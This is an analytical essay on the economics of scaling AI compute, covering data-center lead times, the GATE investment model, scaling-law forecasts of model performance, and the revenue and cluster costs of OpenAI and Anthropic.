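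| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

A cloud customer can reserve chips within days. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes tens of weeks, and Meta needed six months to add 10,000 to one of its clusters. Upgrading a chip factory means waiting 12 to 18 months for new equipment, then months more while engineers install it and reduce the share of defective chips. Building a new factory takes the longest, at around three years, and permits can add more time.

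Across the table, lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in investment. This slows growth because each cluster takes longer to build than the last, so the intervals between clusters lengthen. If every cluster took two years to build, each would arrive two years late, but they could still arrive at the usual intervals.

Edelman and Ho apply this to OpenAI, which they estimated had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but they expect longer lead times to delay it until around 2035. They don't give a formula. One simple rule that reproduces their date is to suppose that 2.2-fold growth takes one year at first, and a year longer after each tenfold increase. If x is the number of tenfold increases needed, the total time in years is:

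(x + x²/2) ÷ log₁₀ 2.2

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.82 tenfold increases, so the formula gives about 10 years, compared with 5.3 years without the longer waits.

The result is sensitive to the added lead time, and Edelman and Ho aren't entirely consistent about it. They start with "around a year" for each tenfold increase, but later use eight months as their main figure and call four months plausible. Under the same rule, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2034 with a lead time of eight months, or about 2032 with four.

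Their forecast covers a developer's whole stock of computing. They say single training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share of their chips.

Edelman and Ho raise several doubts about their own argument. The argument assumes that investors cannot judge a model's returns until it is on sale. Better benchmarks might reveal a model's economic value earlier, and researchers might find scaling laws that predict its effect on productivity. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built the first Colossus data center in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes about two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could spend heavily to speed up construction. Even so, Edelman and Ho doubt that such measures would prevent a slowdown.

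### Computing growth since the forecast

The slowdown hadn't reached the leading developers by late 2026. OpenAI's data center capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about fourfold a year over that period, because newer chips do more work per watt. Spending has accelerated. Edelman and Ho based their figure of 2.2-fold growth on OpenAI's spending between mid-2024 and mid-2025, but in November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the company's computing budget was growing threefold a year. Anthropic's was growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

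The rule that reproduces their 2035 date gives 2.0-fold growth in the first year, compared with 2.2-fold without longer lead times. Ordinary variation could easily hide that difference in a single year. But actual growth was well above both figures, which is some evidence against a slowdown that starts right away. Some of the extra spending went on higher rental prices, but outside forecasts for power capacity also implied 2.5- to 3-fold growth at both developers in 2026.

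Leading developers can avoid long lead times by taking over capacity that somebody else has already built, an option that Edelman and Ho's table hardly reflects. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Going by Edelman and Ho's table, new capacity at that scale of investment should have taken years. Developers can do this only while others have chips to give up. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20 percent and keeps growing by a third each year, it will reach about 80 percent within five years.

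Total production is therefore a better test of whether physical lead times are slowing growth. Growth in new capacity has slowed to 2.5-fold a year from about sixfold during the surge of 2023, according to Epoch AI, but most of that slowdown came before the forecast. Signs of a further decline aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Data on individual sites offers some support for Edelman and Ho. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one data center doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026, but its list of planned sites points to slower growth. Colossus 2 was due to set a record of 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and no other listed site was due to beat it until October 2027. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million in January 2028. That would be one doubling about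 every ten months, whereas the old pace would have produced a record of about 6.5 million by then. A site missing from the list could still reach that level, but there isn't much time left to build one.

Hyperion is ahead of the schedule Edelman and Ho expected, which had Meta completing the cluster in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the start. The January 2028 estimate may not cover the entire site, but it suggests that Meta will have a very large amount of computing there within about three years of the start.

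Building a campus in phases also helps, because it divides the project into smaller steps, each with a shorter lead time than the whole. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the first 130,000 H100-equivalents were running in September 2025. The total had reached about 510,000 by May 2026 and was expected to reach a million that November. OpenAI could use the first buildings while its partners were still working on the last.

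The weakest part of the lead-time argument is probably the assumption that investors wait for sales to justify the next step. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with these plans. Lenders had the results of earlier models, but they provided much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. If enough lenders do this, developers can order the next cluster while the previous one is still under construction, and growth can continue even though each cluster takes longer to build.

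The forecast of an early slowdown looks wrong so far. Its most important claim is harder to judge because it concerns projects of $300 billion or more, which need new chip factories. No developer had built anything close to that size by late 2026.

### What a planner sure of the returns would spend

An investor who knew in advance how much each increase in computing would be worth would have no reason to go in steps. The most detailed attempt to work out what such an investor would do is Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025), a mathematical model of AI and the world economy. According to Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion under GATE's default settings. That was about 24 percent of world output and around 60 times what the five largest hyperscalers spent that year.

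In GATE, investment buys chips and pays for research on better chips and algorithms. The resulting computing power trains and runs AI systems, which take over a growing share of human tasks. That raises output, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI. The model uses "effective compute," which is physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Above a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in effective training compute automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do all of them at about 10^36.5 FLOP. That figure comes from highly uncertain estimates based partly on the human brain.

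GATE also models how tasks depend on one another. At the default setting, unlimited AI labor in half of all tasks would multiply the economy's effective labor by only about 2.9, or by 5.8 if all the displaced workers moved to the other half. The biggest gains come as the last tasks that need human labor are automated.

A single "social planner" makes every investment decision in the model. The planner divides the world's output between consumption, AI and other investment to maximize the well-being of an average household over time. By default, the planner knows exactly how many tasks a given amount of computing automates, and that full automation is possible. The planner starts spending early because each year of delay postpones an enormous gain.

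GATE includes a penalty for expanding chip supply too quickly. With the default settings in Epoch AI's documentation, the cost rises with roughly the fourth power of the pace. The model starts from $200 billion of yearly spending on computing, so a planner that put the whole $25 trillion into chips would spend 125 times as much but get only about four times as many. GATE therefore treats the difficulty of building quickly as a higher price, which a planner willing to spend enough can always pay. Edelman and Ho argue that the delay remains however much an investor is willing to spend.

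An optional setting takes away some of the planner's knowledge. Under this setting, described in the full *GATE* paper, the planner considers several scenarios in which automation stops at different ceilings. For example, the planner might give a 50 percent chance to a ceiling at half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance to a ceiling at 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance to full automation. Once AI can do more than half of all tasks, the lowest ceiling is ruled out, and Bayes' rule scales up the rest:

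0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60% for the ceiling at 80 percent

0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 40% for full automation

(The documentation gives 55 and 45 percent for the same example, because it splits the eliminated 50 percent evenly between the remaining scenarios. That isn't Bayes' rule, and it doesn't match the formula in the paper.)

Learning in GATE works differently from the example with the intermediate model. The scenarios are identical until one of them hits its ceiling, so the planner learns nothing about which is true until AI passes a ceiling, and then learns it with certainty. The planner never receives misleading signals or gains confidence gradually. The most optimistic scenario is also the true one in every GATE simulation, so a cautious planner is always too cautious in hindsight.

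Potlogea and Ho modeled a planner who gives equal odds to full automation and to automation stopping at 30 percent of tasks. They also reduced the payoff from research, because a company can't keep all the benefits of its discoveries. The lower payoff alone made almost no difference to initial investment, but together with the uncertainty it cut initial investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still around $16 trillion a year.

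The $4 trillion row in the earlier table suggests why uncertainty has such a limited effect. When the payoff is large enough compared with the cost, building is justified even at poor odds, and waiting for better information is less valuable. The payoff from full automation is so large that a planner with a 50 percent chance of reaching it still wants to spend heavily at once.

### Why critics doubt the $25 trillion figure

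When Epoch AI released GATE, it called the model's initial level of investment unrealistic and recommended using the results only as a rough guide to how AI and the economy might interact. One reason it gave was that AI in GATE can replace people in every task without extra equipment, even though physical work would need robots. Potlogea and Ho also considered the model's default forecast of 23 percent world economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

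In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the odds of such growth at about one in a thousand. They object that the planner in effect receives all the gains from automation, which no company could expect. This difference can change whether to train an intermediate model first. Suppose a $100 billion cluster has a 30 percent chance of being worth $4 trillion to society, but its developer could collect only $400 billion. A planner acting for society should build the cluster immediately, while the developer should first train the $10 billion intermediate model.

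Benzell also points out that GATE leaves out duplicated training. Five leading laboratories may each pay to learn much the same thing, so he would divide the model's training figures by five. He thought this might delay the model's results by only about a year, because it works with such large multiples of computing. Both economists worried more about the assumptions on automation. One of these is how wide a range of computing separates modest automation from full automation, and nobody has good evidence for that number. When Fradkin changed it from 55 to 40 percent, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Even with the most pessimistic settings they tried, the model produced 10 percent growth within about a decade.

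In a review that Epoch AI published alongside the model, the economist Ben Golub praised its treatment of technology but called some of its cost assumptions controversial. He also questioned whether the world invests too little in AI research. Companies ignore some of the benefits of their research to others, but also some of the risks, and a planner who counted both might prefer to go more slowly.

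Not all criticism of GATE points towards lower investment. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought the model too conservative because, in his view, it effectively ignores what AI systems could do once they are faster or better than people at research. Even its most aggressive preset was slower than the outcome he thought most likely.

Potlogea and Ho still see the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they admit they can't fully explain the gap between $25 trillion and actual spending. Much of the gap probably comes from what GATE leaves out. The model has no competing companies, interest rates or lenders, so its planner can spend a quarter of the world's output without persuading anyone to provide the money.

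## What an intermediate model can show before it earns money

In the worked example, training a $10 billion intermediate model first was the better plan only if its results had more than a 62.5 percent chance of correctly predicting whether the $100 billion cluster would succeed. Sales are the most direct evidence, but they come late. Before a model goes on sale, its developer can measure how well it predicts text, how it scores on tests and how much useful work it does. A case for funding the next cluster has to connect all three. Developers can use small runs to estimate how well a large model will predict text, which is the most reliable link but the furthest from revenue. How well the model predicts text suggests how it will score on tests, and the scores suggest what customers might pay for.

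### Predicting the loss

During pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this, and is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 1.8 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 17 percent (e^−1.8).

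Loss tends to fall smoothly as computing grows, which makes it useful for planning. A common form of scaling law is:

L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

Here C is the training computing in FLOP, and L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find the constants by fitting the curve to small runs. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use these values:

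L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

At 10^20 FLOP, the first term is 0.85 and the loss is 2.55. Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the part of the loss above 1.7 by 30 percent.

The form of the curve matters a lot. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys earlier work and finds that nearly all studies that leave out L₀ get an exponent of about 0.05, as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) originally did. With L₀ included, the exponent is about 0.154. Near 10^20 FLOP, the two curves have almost the same slope, so suppose that both start from a loss of 2.55:

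| Training computing (FLOP) | Loss with L₀ | Loss without L₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 10^21 | 2.29 | 2.27 |
| 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 1.83 | 1.39 |
| 2 × 10^27 | 1.76 | 1.10 |
| 2 × 10^29 | 1.73 | 0.87 |

The curves differ by only 1 percent at 10^21 FLOP, so a developer whose largest test run used that much compute could hardly tell them apart, even though they differ by almost 25 percent at GPT-4's scale.

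### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results

The best-known prediction of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and fitted a curve that included L₀. Shortly after the GPT-4 run started, and without using any of its partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate. This kind of evidence is cheap, since a ten-thousandth of a $500 million run costs $50,000.

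OpenAI also predicted scores on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. Pass rates on the hardest problems are difficult to estimate because small models almost never solve them, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing, it fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did much better.

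These forecasts gave OpenAI more confidence that GPT-4's training was working, but they didn't help it decide whether to fund the run, which was already under way. For someone planning a larger cluster, being able to predict the model's loss reduces the risk that the run will fail for technical reasons, but it doesn't show that anyone will want the model.

### Whether small gains in loss matter

According to the formula with L₀, a run with 10,000 times GPT-4's computing would lower the loss only from 1.83 to 1.73. Gundlach and colleagues argue that because the gains shrink in this way, heavy spending will eventually bring little advantage. They compare a developer that increases its spending on computing 3.6-fold a year with one that always spends $1,000 on a model. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. The big spender's loss falls faster at first, but both developers' losses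 approach the same L₀, so the gap peaks after about three years and then narrows. If they are right, much cheaper models will later reduce the lead that a $200 billion cluster provides.

The timing depends on the exponent. With an older value of 0.057, the gap peaks after about ten years. The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models in a fixed price range were catching up with the best models on a test of knowledge and reasoning, but among models of a fixed size, the gap seemed constant or growing.

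They also acknowledge that very small differences in loss may correspond to large differences in capability. Loss is an average over all tokens, and only a few depend on, say, getting a calculation right. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is a decisive step in reasoning, and that the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.5. The model's typical probability of getting such a step right rises from 5 to 61 percent, but its average loss falls by only 0.0025, a twelfth of the improvement the formula gives for going from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP.

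Long tasks also magnify small gains in per-step accuracy. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 20-step task 12 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes it 67 percent of the time.

I find this reply convincing as a defense of large models, but it makes loss weaker evidence for investors. If the most valuable improvements barely affect the average loss, a lender can't use an accurate forecast of that average to predict whether they will happen.

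### From loss to test scores

Test scores are closer to what customers want, but they are harder to extrapolate. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reexamined models from earlier studies and found that, in most cases, task scores followed no predictable scaling law. Some rose and fell as models grew, some had no trend and some jumped suddenly. A curve that worked in one experimental setup could fail in another. Models with nearly the same loss can also have substantially different scores, according to earlier research cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

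*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more optimistic. It fits benchmark accuracy directly to training computing, without predicting loss first, and gets good results. The two findings are compatible if only some tasks scale predictably, and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* recommends checking each task before relying on a forecast. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI argues that once performance on a task starts to show real improvement with scale, it usually keeps improving predictably.

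One reason to make intermediate models fairly large is that smaller models may all score zero on the tasks that would justify a $200 billion cluster, which would leave no trend to extrapolate. A model at a tenth of the full scale may be the first to solve some of those tasks.

### Predicting the returns to reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure gains from later training, which are a growing part of how models improve. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to create reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, receives a reward when it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked.

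Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested whether the early part of such training predicts the rest. Since a pass rate can't exceed 100 percent, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model makes half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at about 2, as in one of the paper's fits, the model makes 80 percent of the possible gain at twice C_mid and 94 percent at four times C_mid.

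Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems and tested it on 1,000 other problems from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. A curve fitted to results from the first 50,000 chip-hours of training closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Three repeated runs of the same method gave an error margin of about 2 percentage points for the fitted curve's ceiling.

The ceiling depended on the training method. More precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised it from 52 to 61 percent. Some methods that looked better at small scale ended up worse, so a developer that picked the best performer in a small test could choose the wrong method.

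In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to accurately predict how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn math. But the advantage of size shrank above 32 billion parameters. The math training barely helped with code or science questions, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

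A newer test gives more reason for caution. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training: an S-curve, and a line that gains the same amount each time computing doubles. Both fitted almost perfectly, but the fit did not show whether scores would later flatten out. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computing, forecasts held up for math but were less reliable for coding and planning. Scores for a model trained only on math stayed closer to the line, while those for a model trained on math and code flattened out, so the line increasingly overpredicted them.

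Pretraining results still help predict how a model will perform after reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. They found a similar pattern in a check with a math model. But they also found that a run has to be very long before anyone can reliably estimate its ceiling.

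Forecasts that extrapolate further in scale have worked in a simpler setting, where software learned to play two video games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted results there for runs up to 100 times larger.

| Source | What it predicted | How far it extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4's loss | At least 10,000 times the computing |
| OpenAI | GPT-4's coding pass rate | At least 1,000 times the computing |
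| *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* | Skill at two video games | Up to 100 times the computing |
| Khatri and colleagues | Math after reinforcement learning | 2 times the computing |
| Cheng and colleagues | Math, coding and planning after reinforcement learning | Nearly 2 times the computing |
| Tan and colleagues | Efficiency at learning math | 2.25 times the model size |

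A tenfold increase in compute from one cluster to the next is smaller than the increase the GPT-4 forecasts covered, but larger than those covered by tests of reinforcement learning on language models. Those tests also used very little compute by industry standards. Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 100,000 chip-hours, while a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 112 million on an older chip. Developers may have better forecasts that they haven't published.

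### From test scores to useful work

Epoch AI argues that existing benchmarks, despite their flaws, cover many abilities that would be useful in real jobs, and that there is some evidence from software and biology that progress on benchmarks goes along with progress in practice. Still, two tests of the same skill can disagree. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compared that model with the older GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

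| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (math) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

o3-mini scored much higher than the other models on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in open-source software, but came last on SWE-Lancer, which consists of paid freelance jobs. It completed SWE-Lancer jobs worth about $90,000, compared with $186,000 for GPT-4.5. An investor who saw only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was more useful for programming.

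*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of this problem. AI systems might improve at the narrow tasks in AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable work. A developer could then see rapid progress in its own laboratory that never leads to comparable growth in sales.

### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth

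OpenAI probably hoped that GPT-4.5 would become GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The model used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and it succeeded by the standard of scaling laws. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow extrapolated benchmark scores from eight of Meta's Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 was on or above the trend. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the model was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm."

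Cheaper models did better than GPT-4.5 at important tasks. o3-mini beat it in math, science and one of the two coding tests. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and had seen this as a disaster. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run. Its price per token was 10 to 15 times GPT-4o's, according to the technical notes *GPT 4.5*, and at launch OpenAI wasn't sure it would keep offering the model to software developers in the long term.

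OpenAI then put more effort into reasoning training on a smaller model, which became GPT-5. In Epoch AI's rough example, if a model needs $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, developers using the new reasoning methods could match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. The final run became cheaper, but total spending didn't fall. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

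So the weak result redirected investment without reducing it. The larger budget may have reflected plans made before GPT-4.5 came out, so it doesn't show that disappointment led OpenAI to spend more. OpenAI also had a promising alternative in reasoning training. If that hadn't worked, the same result might have led to lower spending.

The move away from larger training runs was temporary. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more computing than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra used an estimated total of more than four times the computing used to pretrain GPT-4.5.

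Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is a less well-documented case. Meta announced it in April 2025, while it was still in training, and said it already beat GPT-4.5 on several science and math benchmarks. Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's computing but, according to Epoch AI, didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models. Without Meta's internal forecasts, outsiders can't tell whether Behemoth performed worse than its scaling law predicted or, like GPT-4.5, matched the prediction but still lost to models built with better methods.

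Meta also kept investing after Behemoth. It continued to build the enormous Hyperion site, but it needs computing for advertising and its social networks too, so the site is weak evidence of how Meta judged one model. The evidence of a shift towards reinforcement learning is more direct. Khatri and colleagues did much of their work at Meta, using more than 400,000 chip-hours. In 2026, Meta reported that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps. A straight-line fit of this kind overpredicted one of Cheng and colleagues' two runs.

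### What developers know and investors don't

A developer sees the loss curves, the failed experiments and the models it decides not to release, while outside investors mostly see what the developer chooses to publish. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, for example, didn't disclose the model's size or the amount of computing used to train it, and its graphs showed computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers could see that the forecast had worked, but they couldn't calculate what the next improvement would cost.

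Early access helps some outsiders judge a model's abilities. Latent.Space's early testers, for example, could try GPT-6 Astra on real engineering work. Investors without access had to rely on testers' reviews and the scores in OpenAI's announcement. Testers may find strengths and weaknesses that benchmarks miss, but the developer usually decides who gets to test.

The worked example can show how much this selection matters. The developer's private signal was right 80 percent of the time, and a good signal raised the chance that the cluster would succeed from 30 to 63 percent. Now suppose the developer always publishes impressive results after a good signal, but also finds something impressive to publish after half of the bad ones. An investor who sees impressive results should put the chance of success at:

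(0.24 + 0.03) ÷ (0.38 + 0.31) ≈ 39%

That is exactly what the investor would conclude from good news if the signal were right only 60 percent of the time and the developer published everything. If the developer publishes nothing, the investor should infer a bad signal and put the chance at about 10 percent. (In practice, a developer may also stay silent to protect trade secrets.)

Some investors can ask for information that the public doesn't see. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's backers received its financial projections. Developers also can't select favorable sales figures as easily as favorable benchmarks, which is one reason investors give sales so much weight. Cunningham and colleagues list other figures that developers could feasibly publish, including how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Publishing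 forecasts before a large training run would also help, because investors could then count how many were wrong. In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to register such forecasts for a range of capabilities and hoped other developers would do the same.

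## Revenue as a test of further spending

A developer's sales bring in only part of the cash it needs for its next cluster. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's profile of the company, reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more than they used in the first nine months of 2026. That would buy about a sixth of a one-gigawatt campus. Investors and lenders have to provide the rest, and they look to sales for evidence that they will get their money back.

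Cunningham and colleagues include a loop of this kind in their models of AI progress, in which higher economic output pays for more computing and so for better AI. They calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the responses at each step. Suppose a developer spends 10 percent more on computing, the resulting models raise its revenue by 6 percent, and it then raises its computing budget in proportion. The next spending increases are 6 percent, 3.6 percent and so on, and growth slows to a stop unless something else, such as better algorithms, sustains it. If the first increase had raised revenue by 12 percent, each later increase would be larger than the one before.

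### What a one-gigawatt campus has to earn

How much revenue is enough depends first on what the computing costs its owner each year. A one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, of which roughly two thirds, or $28 billion, is equipment. The other assumptions here are illustrative: the equipment lasts five years, everything else lasts twenty, and investors want a return of 8 percent a year on the whole outlay. The campus then has to earn:

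$28 billion ÷ 5 + $13 billion ÷ 20 + 8% × $41 billion ≈ $9.5 billion a year

That is before power and staff. If the equipment lasts only three years, the figure is about $13 billion.

| Life of the equipment | 8% return | 12% return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13.3 billion | $14.9 billion |
| 5 years | $9.5 billion | $11.2 billion |
| 6 years | $8.6 billion | $10.2 billion |

Charging the return on the full $41 billion every year slightly overstates what the campus needs, since the owner gradually recovers its money. If the 8 percent is charged only on the unrecovered part, the campus would need $8.3 billion a year with equipment that lasts five years and $12.2 billion with equipment that lasts three. Under either method, a two-year difference in equipment life changes the amount needed more than a difference of several percentage points in the return.

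The campus has about 420,000 chips. If customers rent all of them for every hour of the year, $9.5 billion is about $2.60 per chip-hour, and $13.3 billion is about $3.60. An owner that can rent out only 70 percent of those hours needs about $3.70 per chip-hour, even if the equipment lasts five years.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's finances are the easier of the two to follow because the company had to publish its accounts before listing its shares. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, added third-quarter figures. The table's first-quarter loss and its computing costs for the first two quarters are calculated from other figures in the filing, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Sacra and Nolan, 2026).

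| Anthropic in 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in early 2025 Anthropic earned only about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. The ratio has since improved, and this isn't just the result of excluding research costs, because the figures include training new models as well as serving customers.

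The third-quarter operating loss had two main causes. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company said such computing costs significantly more than computing under multi-year deals. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that came from non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing.

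OpenAI is still private, so its figures come mostly from leaks. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarizes its 2025 accounts, which showed revenue of $13.1 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports another operating loss, of $13.5 billion, in the latest quarter.

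At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below what the company had expected. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) takes these figures from a *Wall Street Journal* report that attributed the weak results at least partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash during 2026. The company told *Fortune* that it was "rapidly growing" and that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

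Annualized revenue can be much higher than what a company actually earned over the past year. It is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, though some companies extrapolate from a quarter or even a single day. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October, but its actual revenue over the twelve months to September was only about $35 billion. Landymore describes OpenAI's figure as subscription income plus a projection of how much customers will use its products, but OpenAI declined to explain its method to *Fortune*.

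Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through partners differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If the provider takes $20 (an assumed figure), Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and OpenAI reports $80, although each keeps $80. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product.

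This difference explains why news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion in September and $50 billion in October. The higher figure was an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's sales would be under Anthropic's method. So the OpenAI figure comparable to Anthropic's $80 billion is probably closer to $70 billion than to $50 billion.

Anthropic's accounts can also be used to estimate the sales a developer would need to cover the rent on a campus. In the third quarter, Anthropic's total operating expenses were 1.8 times its computing costs, or 1.6 times without the donation charges. Power for a one-gigawatt campus costs about $0.5 billion a year at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. Including power, a developer renting the whole campus would pay about $10 billion a year. With the same ratio of total expenses to computing costs as Anthropic, it would need $16 billion to $18 billion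 in annual sales to break even, or $22 billion to $25 billion if the equipment lasts only three years.

### How long a model and its chips keep their value

A campus will last many years longer than the first models that run on it. Zhang and colleagues measured how fast models lose sales, using weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch from one company's model to another's by changing one line of code. They followed 62 model versions that were near the frontier at release. The typical version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks of its initial ramp-up, three quarters within twenty weeks, and 96 percent within a year.

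The model itself doesn't change during this time, but customers move to something better. Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the lost share to newer models from rivals and between a tenth and a third to the developer's own newer models. The ranges overlap because the estimates come from different versions of their analysis. Price cuts on older models explain almost none of the loss. How quickly a version loses share also depends on what it is used for. Its share halves in nine weeks among programmers and in about seven months in role-play, but doesn't fall in translation during the first year.

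A model version's sales can stay nearly level even as its share falls. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so a version still on sale at the end of that year earned nearly as much as at the start. But OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If it had grown only as fast as their total revenue, a version's sales would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

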